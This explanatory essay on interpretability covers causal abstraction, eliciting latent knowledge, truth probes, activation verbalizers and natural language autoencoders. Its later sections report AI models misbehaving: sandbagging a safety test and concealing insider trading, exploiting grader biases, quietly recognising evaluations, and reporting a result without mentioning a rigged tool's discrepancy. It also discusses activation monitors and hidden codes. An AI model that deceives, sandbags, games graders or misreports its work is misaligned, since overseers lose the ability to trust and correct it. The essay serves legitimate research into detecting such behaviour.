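| Error | If we make the units differ when both faces smile, the answer is wrong | If we copy in the number from an input with unmatched faces, the answer is wrong in the same way |

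The contrived number meets the first criterion trivially. It also meets the other two if we judge them by the effects of interventions, because the map itself compares the faces for each swap. We could exclude it by requiring a later part of the network to read the result of the comparison directly. Usable information measures this when the decoder is the system's own processing.

Geiger and colleagues apply the permissive reading to the shortcut circuit, which reaches the right answer without comparing the two faces. They think "the two shapes are the same" is represented by the operation an experimenter would use to put the circuit into the corresponding condition, not by a set of the circuit's states. On their view, the circuit represents that the shapes match in the sense that performing this operation would leave its behaviour unchanged. That may be good enough for someone who wants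 to control the circuit, but it is odd to call it knowledge, because the circuit itself never performs the operation.

Interventions also make errors too easy to find, since an experimenter can force almost any state to take the wrong value. Errors that the network makes when running normally are more informative, but if we can map physical states to an algorithm however we like, we can reinterpret any such error as part of a different algorithm. To identify a real error, we have to decide what a state represents on some inputs and then keep that interpretation on others.

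### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues set a similar test for explanations, stricter than their definition of implementation. A mapping found on some inputs should also predict what happens on new ones. Suppose a child who succeeds with shapes and faces can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she has learned to compare relations, she should also succeed at a version of the task with shapes and arrows. If she fails, whatever state tracked matching faces represented sameness only within a limited domain.

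We can try this on the hand-built network by adding a third facial expression, coded as 2, which creates 20 new inputs. H₃ and H₄ are still equal when the faces match and unequal when they don't, and the network answers all 20 correctly. The contrived map has entries only for the original 16 inputs, so it makes no predictions for the 20 new ones.

Interpreting H₃ and H₄ also helps us locate a mistake. Suppose the codes for two faces differ by 200 while the codes for two shapes differ by 1. Both pairs differ, so the relations match, but the output unit's value is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, which means "no match". H₃ and H₄ are still unequal, so the network correctly represents the faces as different, and the error occurs in the last step. We can call this a mistake because we had already established what the units stand for using other inputs.

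Jing Huang and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2025. They located variables in a model for tasks such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers, and used them to predict whether the model would answer correctly when the task changed. Geiger and colleagues give the example of stating the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira, which doesn't affect the comparison. To check whether the model has computed the variable on the new prompt, one of Huang's methods copies it into other runs and tests whether it has its usual effect. Another predicts whether the answer will be correct from the variable's value. On the changed tasks, both predicted correctness better than methods that ignored the causal role of the features they used. Geiger and colleagues say that, roughly, the models succeeded when they had matched the new input to an algorithm they already had.

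This is good evidence that some mappings predict how a model will behave. But new inputs of the same kind are too weak a test, since mappings that exploit parasite features also worked on new sentences and new sums. The new inputs have to differ from the old ones in a way that would expose a wrong mapping. This is harder to do for isolated facts than for general skills. If a model knows the year a minor treaty was signed, there are few new cases to try beyond rephrasing the question or asking about something that follows from the date.

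The test also requires behaviour to predict. Flint's robot vacuum might hold a model of its owners that has never affected how it cleans. We could predict what it would do if it had a reason to use the model, but we would have to think of that reason. The test also requires someone to know the right answers on the new inputs, which is a serious obstacle if the system knows more than we do.

### A reporter that does the work itself

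Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this obstacle in 2021 as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show, and to do that well it has to track what happens in the room. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the AI's internal state could register the theft while every image looked normal.

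To find out, we train a reporter, a second model that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions in plain language. We can supply the right answers only in cases that people understand. Two very different reporters would score perfectly on those cases:

| What happens | Is the diamond there? | Reporter that translates the AI's state | Reporter that predicts what a person would say |
|---|---|---|---|
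| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A theft in view of the camera | No | No | No |
| A theft behind a picture | No | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, which people can't label correctly because the picture fools them too. If people investigate more carefully and add such cases to the training data, the second reporter can learn to predict what careful investigators would conclude, and they will still miss a cleverer theft. Preferring simple reporters doesn't solve the problem either. If the AI thinks about the room in concepts unlike ours, translating them could be more complicated than predicting a person's answer. Christiano and colleagues considered several remedies, including penalties for complicated or slow reporters, and described cases in which they would fail.

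A third reporter might treat the AI's state as a record of the camera images and work out for itself that there has been a theft. Its answers would be true, but they would show that the reporter knows about the theft, not that the AI does. The contrived map had the same fault, because it made the comparison that we wanted to find in the network. This wouldn't matter to an owner who only wants to protect the diamond, but it would matter to someone deciding whether to trust the AI, because an AI that has noticed a theft and behaves as if nothing had happened is more worrying than one that was fooled.

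Researchers can still test their methods on questions whose answers they know. Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained linear probes on prompts where the models answered truthfully and tested the probes on prompts containing "Bob". Their best probe recovered 89% of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training data. So these models still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one. It's less clear how far this applies to a model that learned to mislead people in some other way, because fine-tuning a model to respond to one name may leave most of its processing unchanged.

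### Looking for truth without labels

Logic offers another way to find a model's knowledge when nobody can supply the answers. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so whatever in the network represents truth should give them opposite values. Collin Burns and colleagues built a method on this in 2022, called contrast-consistent search. They turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no", and train a linear probe p to give each text a probability of being true. Training minimises the average of

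[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, which would give a loss of 0.25 per question. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues also subtract the average activations of the "yes" texts from the activations of each "yes" text, and do the same for the "no" texts, so that the probe can't just detect which word is there.

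Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe's answers were on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own. The probe also stayed accurate when prompts led the models to answer wrongly. This was impressive for a method trained without correct answers. However, a probe that labelled every true statement false and every false statement true would satisfy the formula equally well, so someone still has to decide which of the probe's two labels means "true".

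In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that the formula doesn't pick out truth at all. Let h(q) be any property of a question q that is either 1 or 0, such as whether q contains an even number of letters. Now let

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the first term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the second term is zero too. A set of 20 questions has 2²⁰ such labellings, more than a million, and all of them meet this standard perfectly. As with Putnam's rock, the condition is too easy to meet because it restricts only how the labels relate to each other.

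The proof allows p to be any function. Burns and colleagues used only linear probes, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the method often fails even with this restriction. When they added either "banana" or "shed" at random to film reviews, the methods they tested tended to detect which word was there instead of whether the review was favourable. When the text mentioned the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods tended to detect Alice's opinion, which is a small version of the reporter that predicts what a person would say.

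The banana result is surprising given the limits of linear probes. To satisfy the formula, the probe must give a high value to "banana" with "yes" and to "shed" with "no", and a low value to the other two combinations. A weighted sum of separate records of the added word and the answer can't do this, just as it can't show whether two inputs are equal. The network's activations must therefore combine the added word with the answer, although the combination has no obvious use. If networks form many combinations of this kind, a linear probe could satisfy the formula using many features other than truth.

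### Probes for truth and deception since 2025

Later researchers mostly went back to training probes on labels and relied on tests in new settings. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) trained linear probes on simple cases, such as statements a model made when told to be honest or to deceive. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, in which Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. When they set the threshold to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, their probe caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive responses. This is strong evidence that the probe detects something that simple and realistic deception have in common. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still thought it didn't perform well enough to be a robust defence.

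Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, also in 2025, defined knowledge in a way that a probe can measure. A model's knowledge of a question is the fraction of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. Three correct phrasings and four wrong answers make twelve pairs, so if the method ranks nine of them correctly, the model's knowledge of the question is 0.75. The method can score answers using the model's visible outputs, such as the probability it gives to each answer, or using a probe on its activations.

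Three models had on average 40% more knowledge when measured by internal scores than by visible ones. In some cases the probe ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, yet the model didn't produce a correct answer once in 1,000 attempts. A small probe can't store the answers to questions it hasn't seen, so the information must have come from the model. But the model didn't use it to answer the question. The model knows the answer perfectly by Gekhman's definition. By Harding's criteria, its state doesn't represent the answer for that task, though it may for another, such as judging an answer that someone else proposes.

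### Translating activations into text

A probe tests for a property that someone chose in advance. *LatentQA* introduced a more open-ended tool, a language model that answers questions in ordinary sentences about another model's activations. The answering model has learned many facts about the world and can reason, so it can much more easily than a linear probe supply an answer itself rather than read it from the activations.

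Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether two translators of this kind needed the activations to answer questions about facts, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the same language model only the original text and the question. The table shows the average accuracy over six kinds of question.

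| What the model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for the whole text, after training to read them | 64% | 61% |
| The activation for a single word or part of a word, with no training | 38% | 27% |
| The text itself | 64% | 68% |

The translators should have beaten the model that saw only the text if they were using information found only in the activations, but they didn't. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations. An ordinary model that answered from the reconstructed text was right about 64% of the time, the same as the trained translator. A translator could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge. When Li and colleagues used facts that the translator knew but the model whose activations it was translating didn't, the translator often gave its own answers as if they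 were that model's.

This shows that a translator can pass the usual tests without reading anything from the activations beyond the text, so those tests are no evidence about what the other model knows. The activations may still contain more than the text. Facts that only one of the two models has learned make a much better test.

### Checking the translation by reversing it

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe, have no questions to answer. One copy of a model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* gives the reason for this design, which is that nobody can check directly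 whether a description is accurate without already knowing what the activation encodes. Training rewards both copies for lowering the error of the reconstruction. The score is

1 − (average squared error) ÷ (variance of the activations),

so 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. The trained pairs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well and still contain false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's description named a chronicle that doesn't appear in the text. Such a detail can help the reconstructor because it points to the right subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. Claims about general themes were more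 reliable than names or quotations, and so were claims that recurred at several nearby words. They could check only claims about the text, so the results don't show how often the verbalizer's claims about the model's thinking are wrong.

The two copies might also develop a private code, in which ordinary-looking sentences mean something else to the reconstructor. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor mostly used the plain meaning of the words.

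Neither check settles whether the verbalizer adds knowledge of its own. In one test, researchers had trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the system that graded it, such as a bias toward recipes with chocolate. The model had learned of these biases from made-up documents about an Oxford study. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the study, even though the autoencoder wasn't trained on those documents. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, so it had learned about the study too. This hardly matters to an auditor, because the model has also learned whatever the copy remembers, but it does matter if we want to say that the model had the study in mind while it wrote a recipe. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the grading system behind them. This suggests that the descriptions depend on what a layer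 contains, though the two autoencoders might differ for other reasons.

### Does the model know that it is being tested?

The researchers were more careful with the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognises a test without saying so, which nobody can check directly. They translated activations into descriptions at 50 random points in each response and counted the response if any description indicated awareness of a test. In ordinary coding sessions, they counted 2 of 50 responses, both from conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 real evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

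This shows that the descriptions carry information about whether a conversation is a test, but a verbalizer could recover the text and guess that from it. When the researchers rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests, the rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations they tried. This is weak evidence against guessing, because a verbalizer that guessed from the text would also have changed its guesses. In another experiment, the researchers kept the questions the same and added a vector to the activations that pushed the model towards or away from recognising a test. The rate rose and fell accordingly in all six evaluations they tried. The verbalizer must therefore have been responding to more than the wording of the questions, although the vector could also have changed the model's responses.

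The paper's best evidence that a description captured something the model used comes from a toy example. The researchers asked the model for a random odd number, while a hidden instruction indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers then took a description of an activation from the hidden instruction, changed "reward" to "penalty", and had the reconstructor turn both versions back into activations. When they added the difference to the model's own activation, the model gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than with a random change of the same kind. The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so the switch to them must have come from the model's own computation. The behaviour is fragile, though, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it reliably through the public version of the model.

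A linear readout can add fewer inferences of its own than a verbalizer can. The Jacobian lens, for example, reads concepts from a layer by estimating how small changes there affect what the model computes later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, gave less weight to the noisiest estimates and filtered out spurious words, and found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Their readout is still a single linear map for each layer, so it can't solve a problem itself, as a verbalizer might, but it would also miss anything the model stores in a form that no linear map can isolate.

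Reading activations matters more as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. A monitor that only has to pick out conversations for closer study can get some details wrong and still be useful, but we need a second method to establish what a model knew in a particular case.

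In one example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, and rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. A separate analysis of which internal features contributed to the answer found that a feature for numbers ending in 91, active while the model was still reading the problem, outweighed the tool's result. We can therefore say with some confidence that the model had the right answer and used it. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the word where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded from the descriptions alone that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive anyone.
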